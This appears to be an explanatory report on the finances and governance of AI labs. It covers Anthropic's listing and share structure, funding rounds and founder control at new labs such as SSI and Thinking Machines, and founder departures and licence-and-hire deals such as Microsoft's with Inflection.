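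Published valuations differ because they are based on different share counts. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. That implies a total of about 17 billion shares before the listing. That total is much higher than the number of ordinary shares issued, probably because it includes shares that employees and holders of convertible notes could claim later.

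| What is counted | Shares | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Class A and Class N shares only | about 13.2 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| All shares that people own or could claim, before the listing | about 16.9 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| The same, plus the 1.4 billion new shares | about 18.4 billion | $1.5 trillion |

*Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) uses the highest of these figures. *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (Euronews, 2026) reports a first trade at $111.50, which put the company on track for a $2 trillion valuation. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports a close of just over $97, or about $1.8 trillion on the widest count. Stan also notes that Senator Elizabeth Warren had written to Dario Amodei in October to warn that the listing could bring risk into the financial system.

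Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, five times its revenue, yet Mowshowitz calculates that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. Most of the loss came from notes that investors could convert into shares. Suppose a note gives its holder the right to 10 million shares. If the share price rises from $100 to $300, the note's value rises from $1 billion to $3 billion, and the company has to record a $2 billion loss even though it has paid nothing. Operating results exclude this effect. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, after spending $5 billion on short-term compute.

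### Overtaking OpenAI

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Anthropic's latest valuation at the time was $380 billion. By the end of May, Anthropic's valuation had risen to $965 billion, while OpenAI's was unchanged.

Anthropic's revenue also gained on OpenAI's. In 2025 OpenAI took in about $13 billion and Anthropic $4.6 billion. In March 2026 OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month, while Anthropic was averaging about $1.6 billion. Anthropic's average more than doubled in the following quarter, to almost $4 billion a month.

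It is harder to say who has led since then, because OpenAI is still private and does not have to publish quarterly accounts. The two companies may also treat sales through cloud partners differently. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, a lab could record either $100 or $80 as revenue. Nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through cloud marketplaces, so the choice could affect the comparison considerably.

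### Who controls the company

Anthropic has separated ownership from control by creating five classes of shares, only two of which entitle their holders to part of the company's profits.

| Class | Holder | Voting power | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F (one share) | The seven founders jointly | 50.1% of votes on most other matters, including the other directors | No |
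| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | At most 49.9% of votes on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and a majority of the board can dismiss the chief executive. But the trustees do not manage Anthropic, and their share gives them no vote on most questions that go to shareholders, such as a proposal from an investor.

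The founders, by contrast, decide most shareholder votes but elect only a minority of the board. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the listing price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Their control does not depend on keeping those shares. If most of the founders cannot agree, their Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The Class F share lapses if the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board would then change to staggered three-year terms, which would slow a takeover.

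Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must weigh the interests of people the company affects, along with profit and the company's stated purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how the directors balance these interests. People harmed by an AI system cannot sue under this rule unless they also own enough shares.

### Doubts about the trust

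The trust's secrecy was a common complaint. The Wall Street Journal described the trust as opaque in an article that Bilanz republished in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). In early October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement. Anthropic published it later that month as an exhibit to its prospectus.

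The published prospectus did not settle whether the trust is strong enough. Mowshowitz concludes from it that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic had defended a similar provision in 2023, when it described the trust as an experiment and said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Such a provision is a reasonable precaution against incompetent trustees, but it also makes the trust weakest when the founders and staff are on the same side of a dispute.

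Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, among other fields. The four trustees at the listing were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them made a career in AI safety research. Paul Christiano, a career AI safety researcher, left the trust in 2024.

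The trust also lost its majority on the board when one of its directors resigned in May 2026. The seat was still empty in November, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. According to loops, Dario Amodei could break a tie as chief executive before the listing. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat.

Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters on these arrangements. In the prospectus, it describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The founders' record partly supports this argument, but the company wrote it to justify the founders' power.

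In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expects the listing to put more pressure on the structure. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, but they can sell, and a falling share price would hurt employees who own stock. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but he was back as chief executive within days, largely because nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Directors chosen by Anthropic's trust could face the same threat if they tried to remove Amodei or delay a profitable model.

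## How do new labs raise a billion dollars without a product?

Anthropic raised most of its money after customers had started paying for Claude, but many newer labs have raised a billion dollars or more with nothing to sell. Their investors are paying for the founders' reputations and for a small chance of owning part of the next OpenAI or Anthropic. A stake in such a company could be worth so much that even a 1% chance of getting one can justify the price. Chip and cloud companies have another reason to invest, because they sell the computing power that the labs will spend much of the money on.

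*Etzioni on AI the virgin unicorns* lists twelve labs, not all of them spinouts, that had raised a total of about $30 billion without a full commercial product. Their combined valuation was about $127 billion.

### From the pitch to the signed deal

Founders normally show investors a product, a market and a revenue forecast. When Thinking Machines raised its seed round in 2025, Murati had "no disclosed product, financials or business strategy", according to the Financial Times journalist Robin Wigglesworth, quoted in Future Nexus. Etzioni reports that one investor called her pitch "the most absurd pitch meeting" because Murati "couldn't answer any questions" about what she was building. She may have had a plan that she chose not to share, since the company launched Tinker about three months after the round closed.

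Less famous founders have also raised money on an idea alone. Ben Spector, a 25-year-old doctoral student at Stanford, had a new approach to training models but no product in mind and no near-term plan to make money. His lab, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. Kate Clark described his case in a January Wall Street Journal article, which Low (2026) republished in *Billion-Dollar AI Startups With No Products, No Revenues, Eager Investors*.

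Next, the lab finds a lead investor, which negotiates the price and terms and usually buys a large part of the shares. Other investors then join on the same terms. Andreessen Horowitz led Thinking Machines' round, and McKay reports in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Raises $2B for Thinking Machines* that the minimum investment was $50 million. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led Discovery Loop's round, but Dean writes that more than 200 individuals also took part, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

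A new lab has no revenue on which a lead investor can base the price, so in practice much depends on how much money the lab needs and how much of the company its founders will give up. If they need $2 billion and will sell a sixth of the company, the valuation after the investment has to be $12 billion, as it was for Thinking Machines. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) gives the company's value before the investment as $10 billion.

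Labs often arrange computing power and funding at about the same time. In April 2025 Google agreed to sell SSI access to its own AI chips, called TPUs. The same week, Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported that Google's owner, Alphabet, had bought shares in SSI. Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced a similar arrangement in March 2026. Nvidia made a "significant investment" of undisclosed size, and Thinking Machines agreed to deploy at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion. Thinking Machines will therefore have to rent most of this capacity from companies that can afford to build it, or raise far more money.

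The investment contract sets out who controls the company and who gets paid first if someone buys it. Venture investors usually receive preferred shares, which entitle them to recover their money from a sale before founders and employees get anything.

### What the investors received

The amounts often indicate whether a valuation includes the new money. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion at $5.1 billion, Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million at $4.65 billion, and Humans& raised $480 million at $4.48 billion. Subtracting the investment leaves exactly $4 billion each time. Each lab and its investors probably agreed on that round number and then added the new money. The same subtraction for AMI Labs leaves $2.47 billion, so its $3.5 billion valuation more likely excludes the new money. According to Rojas, Mirendil did not disclose a valuation in November, so the table gives the figure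 reported during its talks with investors.

| Lab | Date | Raised | Valuation | Includes the new money? | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Unclear | 17% or 20% |
| SSI | April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Probably | 6% |
| SSI | July 2026 | $5 billion (reported) | Not published | | Unknown |
| Thinking Machines | July 2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion | Yes | 17% |
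| AMI Labs | March 2026 | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion | Probably not | 23% |
| Ineffable Intelligence | April 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion | Probably | 22% |
| Recursive Superintelligence | 2026 | $650 million | $4.65 billion | Probably | 14% |
| Mirendil | June 2026 | $200 million | about $1 billion | Unclear | 17% or 20% |
| Mirendil | November 2026 | $1 billion | $5 billion (reported during talks) | Unclear | 17% or 20% |
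| Discovery Loop | December 2026 | $1.2 billion | Not published | | Unknown |

Most of these labs sold between a seventh and a quarter of the company. The exception is SSI's 2025 round, in which new investors paid twice as much as the first group for a stake about a third the size. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup*, reported in February that SSI was negotiating at a valuation of more than $30 billion, six times its value the previous September, and still had no revenue.

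The valuation at which Nvidia invested in SSI in 2026 is unknown. *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026) attributes the $5 billion figure to one person briefed on the deal, and neither company disclosed the terms. If SSI was still worth $32 billion before the investment, Nvidia received 13.5% of the company, and if SSI was worth more, Nvidia received less.

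### Why a small chance can be enough

Suppose an investor pays $1 billion for 20% of a lab, at a post-money valuation of $5 billion. The lab later sells more shares to pay for computing, which halves the stake to 10%. If the lab eventually becomes worth $1.5 trillion, about as much as Anthropic at its listing, the stake is worth $150 billion. Even if the shares are worthless in every other case, the investor breaks even on average with a 1 in 150 chance of this outcome.

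An investor who buys in at a $32 billion valuation needs much better odds. The same $1 billion buys 3.1% of the company, which falls to 1.6% after dilution. That stake would be worth $23.4 billion, so the required chance rises to about 4.3%.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance needed at $5 billion | Chance needed at $32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.67% | 4.3% |
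| Later rounds cut the stake by three-quarters instead of half | 1.3% | 8.5% |
| The investor wants 20% a year and waits five years | 1.7% | 10.6% |
| The investor has an even chance of recovering the $1 billion by selling the team | 0.33% | 2.1% |

The last row matters because a failed lab may still employ people whom a larger company wants. Adept's investors roughly got their money back this way, and Character.AI's did better. If investors expect to recover half their money on average this way, they need only half the chance of a huge success.

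But investors can't rely on a sale of the team to recover their money. Adept had raised about $415 million, so its investors needed a much smaller payment than SSI's would. A buyer can also hire the best researchers one at a time and pay the investors nothing. Clark reports that the largest technology companies have offered individual AI experts more than $300 million. Radical Ventures treats a sale as the middle outcome, between reaching the frontier and running out of money. It warns that some deals limit what investors receive, that there are few likely buyers, and that regulators are examining these deals more closely.

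The calculation also treats each lab separately, although there is probably not room for many companies worth $1.5 trillion. If 40 labs each sold shares at a $5 billion valuation and at most one could reach $1.5 trillion, about a 27% chance that one of them would do so would make the prices fair on average. An investor could therefore think that all 40 will probably fail and still buy.

Etzioni does a similar calculation for the twelve labs on his list. Early investors aim for ten times their money, so if eleven labs fail, the winner has to be worth ten times the group's $127 billion, or about $1.3 trillion. His estimate leaves out dilution. If later rounds halved the investors' share, the winner would need to be worth about $2.5 trillion.

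A new lab's chance of success is the hardest number to estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic show that it isn't zero, but two successes are too few to tell whether a particular lab's chance is 0.1% or 5%. SSI's 2025 valuation would be absurd at 0.1% but reasonable at 5%.

### Why the headline figure can mislead

A company can raise a round in stages, called tranches, at different prices and announce it as a single sum at a single price. Suppose investors put in $100 million at a post-money valuation of $1 billion and another $100 million soon afterwards at $5 billion. The company can announce that it raised $200 million at $5 billion. But the investors own about 11.8% of it, so on average they paid as if it were worth $1.7 billion. The Information's *Gimlet's Three-Tranche Deal Reveals AI Funding Frenzy* describes a $300 million round of this kind at Gimlet Labs, which works on running AI models.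 The deal raised the company's valuation to about $3 billion, 16 times the last recorded figure.

In other staged deals, the investor pays the later instalments only if the company meets agreed targets. Etzioni notes that biotechnology investors often do this, releasing money as a drug passes each scientific test. Etzioni thinks investors in AI labs take too much risk by paying large sums at once based on the founders' CVs. Staging would be harder for these labs, though, because there is no equivalent of a clinical trial for an unproven theory of intelligence, and the founders can usually find another investor who will pay upfront.

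Part of an investment may also be computing power rather than cash. A cloud company can pay for shares with credit that the lab has to spend on its services. Credit is useful to a lab that would have rented the chips anyway, but the lab cannot pay salaries with it, and its value depends on whether the cloud company charges a fair price. Semafor reported in 2023 that a significant part of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI took this form. The effect is similar when Nvidia pays cash to a lab that then buys or rents its chips. If Nvidia invests $1 billion and the lab spends it all on Nvidia chips that cost $300 million to make, Nvidia has given up only $300 million for its shares, unless it could have sold the same chips to someone else. According to Etzioni, Nvidia has invested in nine of the twelve labs.

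Early reports can be wrong. In September 2026 many news outlets wrote that Thinking Machines was trying to raise $1 billion, the minimum given in The Information's first story. The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports* explains that The Information later changed the sum to between $5 billion and $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, but most of the coverage kept the old number.

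### How founders keep control

Investors put $2 billion into Thinking Machines but reportedly have almost no power to replace its chief executive, Murati, which investors would normally expect with that much money. Palazzolo and Mascarenhas report in *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal* that the terms gave her as many board votes as all the other directors combined, plus one. On a five-member board, the other four directors would have one vote each and Murati would have five. Palazzolo writes in *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage* that this lets her block the sale of the company or the dismissal of an executive.

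The founders also hold shares that carry 100 votes each, according to *Thinking Machines Lab*, a copy of the company's Wikipedia article. At that ratio, they could outvote all other shareholders while owning just over 1% of the company.

Many technology founders, including Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, have shares with extra votes. Zuckerberg can use his to replace directors who oppose him, but each director still has one vote at a board meeting. Fortune's *The new extreme in founder friendly deals* (2025) says Murati's control goes further than his because she can win the board vote itself. Directors' legal duties to the company and employees' ability to leave still limit her power.

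Murati had seen OpenAI's board dismiss Altman with four votes out of six. The terms at Thinking Machines let her outvote all the other directors combined. This protects the company from a similar crisis but removes a way to correct a founder's mistakes. It fits awkwardly with the company's complaint that too few people control AI, although that complaint was about access to the technology.

Investors accept such terms partly because they are competing for a few famous founders. They may also reason that a lab with no product is worth little without its founder, so the power to fire her would not protect much of their money.

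### Why Google backs its own leavers

Google or Alphabet has invested in Discovery Loop, Ineffable, Mirendil and SSI, and Alphabet's venture capital arm, GV, has backed Recursive. All five have founders who once worked at Google, and the labs could one day compete with Google's models.

Dean describes Discovery Loop's seed round as oversubscribed, meaning investors wanted more shares than were on offer. If Alphabet had not invested, he would still have had the money, and Google would have lost its chief scientist without getting a stake in his new company.

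Google also gains customers. Darren Mowry, who runs its partnerships with startups, told Reuters that among companies building large models "the gravity is increasing dramatically over to us". In April 2025 SSI was doing most of its research on Google's TPUs, which helped show other labs that they could do without Nvidia's chips.

Investing in a lab does not guarantee that it will stay a customer. SSI turned to Nvidia in 2026 even though Alphabet was a shareholder. Alphabet would still profit if Nvidia's chips made SSI more valuable.

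Etzioni does not list OpenAI or Meta among the main investors in SSI, Thinking Machines or AMI, the labs their former staff founded. Neither company has a cloud business like Google's, which suggests that Google invests in large part to sell computing power. But its willingness to invest may encourage more of its researchers to leave.

### Thinking Machines and the $50 billion round

Famous founders don't always get the valuation they want. In November 2025, four months after closing its seed round, Thinking Machines was in early funding talks at a valuation of roughly $50 billion, according to OODA Loop's *Murati’s Thinking Machines in Funding Talks at $50 Billion Value*. Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* reports that the company wanted to raise $5 billion, which would have bought investors about a tenth of the company.

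Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, had already left for Meta. Two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went to OpenAI in January 2026, and The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* suggested that the round was in danger. It never closed, which The Next Web blames partly on the departures. Losing these co-founders would have worried any investor, because the team was most of what the company had to offer.

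By September the company had also released Inkling, and its revenue was running at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, though estimates varied. It was in talks to raise money again, at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new investment. Raising $6 billion, the top of the reported range, would bring the valuation to $46 billion, so it had fallen less than the headlines suggested. Стаценко (2026), in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, reported on 6 November that the company was still preparing the round.

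The Next Web calculates that the proposed price is between 80 and 400 times annual revenue. Anthropic's listing valued it at about 30 times its annualized sales that spring. Andreessen Horowitz and the other seed investors would still do well. They paid $2 billion for a sixth of the company, which would be worth $6.7 billion at a $40 billion valuation, or a little less after dilution.

### Willing and sceptical investors

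Ashu Garg of the venture firm Foundation Capital told Clark that the vast majority of neolabs would not overcome their technical difficulties. They would produce something slightly better than existing models, he said, and "if you're incrementally better than alternatives, you don't matter". The investor Howard Marks has called backing such companies "lottery-ticket thinking". Etzioni points to earlier startups that raised large sums on their founders' reputations, such as the video service Quibi, which raised $1.75 billion and lasted six months.

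Many investors who back these labs agree that most will fail. Radical Ventures expects only a few to reach the frontier but argues that one success could pay for all its other investments. David Cahn of Sequoia, which backed Flapping Airplanes, says that people in their mid-20s have historically done the best science, so he is happy to fund a 22-year-old who will spend ten years trying to build AGI. Biotechnology offers some support for investing despite a high failure rate. Etzioni cites a study of 319 biotechnology companies that went public between 1997 and 2016. More than half failed, but the group created over $100 billion in value for shareholders.

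The best precedent for investors willing to fund these labs is OpenAI, which spent seven years on research before ChatGPT and then grew faster than any biotechnology company. But OpenAI and Anthropic were much cheaper when their success was still uncertain. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in May 2023 and 375 times as much by the time it listed. To grow as much from its 2025 valuation of $32 billion, SSI would have to reach $12 trillion. OpenAI's success is therefore a good argument for funding new labs at modest valuations, but it only weakly supports investing at SSI's.

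Fund managers also have less to lose than this reasoning implies, because they usually collect an annual fee on their clients' money whether or not an investment succeeds.

The departures from Thinking Machines have made even enthusiastic investors more careful about whom they fund. Dave Munichiello of GV, another backer of Flapping Airplanes, told Clark that he now wants to know whether founders are motivated by money or by their work, and whether they are "in it for 10 years."

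## Why do some new labs lose their founders or get absorbed?

A larger AI company can recruit a new lab's founders one at a time, as Meta and OpenAI did at Thinking Machines. It can also hire most of the staff at once and pay the lab to license its technology, as Microsoft did with Inflection. The larger company can usually offer more chips and more certain pay than a new lab. But all eleven of Elon Musk's co-founders left xAI even though it had plenty of chips and money.

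### How Microsoft absorbed Inflection without buying it

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in March 2022 with the investor Reid Hoffman and Karén Simonyan, who had also worked at DeepMind. Inflection trained its own language models, and in May 2023 it released Pi, a free chatbot designed to be a sympathetic companion. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several of their colleagues. Most of Inflection's 70 employees moved to Microsoft in what is known as a licence-and-hire deal, but Microsoft did not buy the company.

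Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes the parts of the deal:

1. Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees individually.
2. It paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. The new recruits could then use their earlier work without the risk of a lawsuit, while Inflection could still sell the technology to others.
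3. It paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any right to sue over the hiring.
4. It increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money.
5. It agreed to lend some of the people it had hired back to Inflection for a while, to help the new staff run things.

The CMA removed the sums from its published decision, but Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) reports a total of $650 million. The Decoder splits this into $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the promise not to sue. To The Decoder, the licence fee looked excessive because Inflection's models could not compete with OpenAI's and Google's. The price makes more sense as payment for the team, at about $9 million per employee. A source told Fast Company Middle East that pay for the people Microsoft hired probably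 took the total above $1 billion. Suleyman's pay includes Microsoft shares paid out over ten years, which gives him a reason to stay.

Inflection used the licence fee to pay Greylock, Dragoneer and some other investors 1.5 times what they had invested, according to Hu and Varghese in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*. Fast Company Middle East reports that investors in the first round had been promised this return. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* notes that the fee was only half of the $1.3 billion Inflection had raised in 2023, so it could not have covered such a return for everyone. A return of 1.5 times is poor for venture investors, but much better than a total loss.

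Microsoft told the CMA that it had no reason to buy the whole company, because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not want Pi's users or brand. Hiring people and taking a non-exclusive licence had another advantage, because the American law that requires companies to report large acquisitions and wait for clearance does not usually cover such deals. Inflection also had reason to agree, since the CMA found that it had not managed to build and keep a large audience for Pi. Hoffman had interests on several sides, as a co-founder of Inflection, a partner at Greylock and a director of Microsoft.

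Inflection survived under a new chief executive, Sean White, and turned to selling its models to businesses. In August 2024 it said it would limit free use of Pi to reduce the strain on its chips.

The CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024) formally opened in July 2024 and cleared the deal on 4 September. Microsoft had argued that the deal was not a merger because people had chosen individually to resign and Inflection had kept its products. The CMA disagreed, reasoning that chatbots and their models go out of date so quickly that the development team is the core of the business. Hiring such a team can therefore count as a merger even if the buyer takes nothing else. The CMA approved this deal because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

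Companies therefore cannot avoid British merger review just by hiring a start-up's team instead of buying its shares. But by the same reasoning, regulators would approve many of these deals, because a start-up that agrees to one is often already struggling.

The European Commission also considered Microsoft's deal with Inflection a merger, but dropped its review in September 2024 after the EU's top court limited its power to examine small deals. Germany's competition authority decided that Inflection did too little business in the country for German merger rules to apply. In June 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid review, but the FTC had not challenged the deal by the end of 2025. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.AI, respectively, within five months of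 Microsoft's.

### Departures from SSI and Thinking Machines

In 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy both SSI and Thinking Machines. Their founders refused, and Meta recruited individuals instead. Daniel Gross, SSI's co-founder and chief executive, left in June 2025 to join Meta's superintelligence effort. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes this as poaching. Ilya Sutskever, who took over as chief executive, said only that Gross's time at SSI had been winding down.

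Andrew Tulloch was the first of Thinking Machines' six founders to leave. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that he had turned down a Meta offer that could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years. Meta called that description of the offer inaccurate. He joined Meta that October, and Thinking Machines said he had left for personal reasons.

The largest group left on 14 January 2026. Mira Murati told a staff meeting that she had fired Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the chief technology officer. During the meeting, co-founder Luke Metz and early researcher Sam Schoenholz posted in the company's chat that they were quitting, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Exodus Tests Investor Appetite for a $50 Billion Valuation*. OpenAI announced the same day that it had hired all three. According to reports the next day, at least two more researchers were leaving.

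The two companies gave different accounts of Zoph's exit. The Information reported that Murati told staff she had fired him for poor performance and for talking to competitors. Core Memory reported that the stated reason was "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, told her staff that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was thinking of leaving, and that Murati had fired him on Wednesday. Simo added that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics. Publicly, she wrote that the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks", while Murati said only that her company had parted ways with Zoph, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026).

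*Thinking Machines Lab*, a company profile by Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, summarises later reporting that supports parts of both accounts. Zoph said he had contacted Sam Altman about returning to OpenAI as early as October 2025, so he had been talking to a competitor. Murati had confronted him the previous summer about a relationship with a colleague, and unnamed executives said his work had suffered after he took leave. But in the week they left, Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz also told Murati that they were unhappy with the company's direction and proposed a change in who had the final say. There is no good way to tell whether Zoph's preparations to leave or his trouble with Murati led to his dismissal.

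Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines in July, citing her health. She said she had felt guilty about taking sick leave while the company was rushing to release Inkling. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that her departure left only two of the six founders, Murati and chief scientist John Schulman.

The companies that hired these founders had trouble keeping them too. Fortune (2026) reported that Zoph, by then OpenAI's head of enterprise sales, left again in June after five months. Albergotti (2026) reported in September that Tulloch was leaving Meta and had waited only for the company to launch its new models.

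### How xAI lost eleven co-founders

Musk started xAI in 2023 with eleven co-founders, most of them from leading AI labs. The Decoder (2026) mentions Igor Babuschkin, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI; Kyle Kosic from OpenAI; Tony Wu and Christian Szegedy from Google; and Greg Yang from Microsoft.

Only three of Musk's eleven co-founders at xAI had left by the end of 2025. The other eight left in the first months of 2026, around the time SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI. Fortune (2026) counted nine departures by mid-March. The last to leave was Ross Nordeen, a close associate of Musk's who had come from Tesla, according to The Asia Business Daily's *All 11 xAI Co-Founders Leave Company After Three Years*.

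SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 in a share exchange that reportedly valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. Musk controlled both companies, so the deal was very different from Inflection's with Microsoft. He said the purpose was to build data centres in orbit, which he considers the cheapest way to produce computing power for AI. The merger also joined xAI, which had very large losses, to a company with a profitable business. xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*).

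The founders said little about why they left. Wu thanked Musk and recalled "all those battles we have fought together". Musk said in February that a reorganisation had meant parting with some people, so some of the departures may not have been voluntary. In March, after the co-founder in charge of image generation left, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations (quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*, 2026). In August he reportedly told the staff of Cursor, a coding-tool company that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that xAI had "fallen behind" (The Information, cited in Pearl's *Not 'Used to Losing'*, 2026). Musk's unhappiness with xAI's results is therefore much better documented than any complaint his co-founders had about him.

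### Pay, chips and control

Kahn and Goldman report that large companies attract top researchers with cash packages, some worth millions of dollars, that new labs cannot afford to give many employees. The new labs offer shares instead, but these are hard to sell and can easily become worthless.

Suppose a researcher owns 1% of a lab that has raised $2 billion at a post-money valuation of $12 billion, as Thinking Machines had. The stake is worth $120 million on paper. But the investors' preferred shares usually come first in a sale, so the researcher's payout depends heavily on the price:

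| Sale price | Investors receive | Researcher receives |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $2 billion | Nothing |
| $3 billion | $2 billion | $12 million |
| $6 billion | $2 billion | $48 million |
| $12 billion | $2 billion | $120 million |

A researcher at Meta or Google, by contrast, can sell shares on the stock market, sometimes within months of joining. When the January departures happened, OpenAI and Anthropic were also discussing going public, so their employees could expect to sell fairly soon. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines' staff told Kahn and Goldman that the departures were mostly about money and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The researcher also suggested that Simo had seen a chance to damage Thinking Machines' fundraising.

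Computing power is another reason to move. New labs have few customers to serve, so they can use most of their chips for research, but they may not have enough. Nvidia gives priority to the largest companies because they order so many chips. Thinking Machines announced a large agreement with Nvidia in March 2026, two months after Zoph left. A shortage of chips cannot explain the departures from xAI, which had some of the world's largest AI data centres.

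Disputes over direction are harder to resolve when one founder has nearly all the power. The former researcher said Thinking Machines' staff had been frustrated by its unclear product plans, although the company had recently addressed this. Zoph went to work for Simo, not for OpenAI's head of research, and ended up in sales, which fits the idea that he wanted to be closer to products. Murati could outvote the rest of her board, so co-founders who failed to persuade her had to accept her decision or leave. Musk's co-founders were in much the same position. Terms that protect a chief executive from a revolt may therefore make other founders more likely to leave.

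### Why Anthropic kept its founders

All seven of Anthropic's founders were still with the company when it went public in November 2026, almost six years after they left OpenAI.

Anthropic's founders had chosen one another during years of shared disputes at OpenAI, and two of them are brother and sister, while Musk assembled xAI's team from several companies. But most of Thinking Machines' founders had also been colleagues at OpenAI, so a shared employer is not enough to keep founders together.

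The founders also have equal stakes. Dario Amodei said in a 2025 interview that people had warned him against having seven co-founders, and even more strongly against giving them equal shares. Equal shares remove a common source of resentment and give each founder about as much to gain from staying as the others.

Anthropic's founders may have been less willing to leave over money or status because they believed their work could help prevent a catastrophe. The same belief could also have driven them apart if they had come to disagree about whether the company was still being careful enough. SSI has a similar mission and lost one of its three founders within about a year. Mistral's three founders appear to have stayed together without such a mission.

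Anthropic's revenue grew quickly from 2024, which made its shares more valuable and a future sale of them more likely. That growth cannot explain why the founders stayed through 2021 and 2022, when the company had almost no sales, but rivals were not yet offering researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. By the time rivals did, in 2025, Anthropic's founders were already very rich on paper. Each owned about 1.4% of the company just before the listing, which would have been worth about $870 million at the March 2025 valuation. Their stakes were probably larger in March 2025, because later rounds had not yet diluted them.

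Anthropic had all of these advantages at once, so its case alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Its founders' loyalty may also be a result of its success as well as a cause. People are less likely to quit a company whose value keeps multiplying, and if Anthropic had stalled in 2023, some of the seven founders might have left.

### How the labs founded from 2021 to 2024 turned out

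The table covers ten spinouts that set out to develop general AI models or agents.

| Outcome by December 2026 | Labs |
|---|---|
| Independent at the frontier | Anthropic |
| Independent elsewhere | Mistral, Sakana AI, SSI, Reflection AI |
| Absorbed | Inflection, Adept, Essential AI, xAI |
| Failed | Character.AI |

Some of these labs could go in a different row. Google hired Character.AI's founders two years before Character.AI went bankrupt, so the company was absorbed before it failed. Inflection still exists as a smaller company, and xAI still trains large models inside SpaceX. Absorption was not always bad for investors, since xAI's investors received shares in a much larger company.

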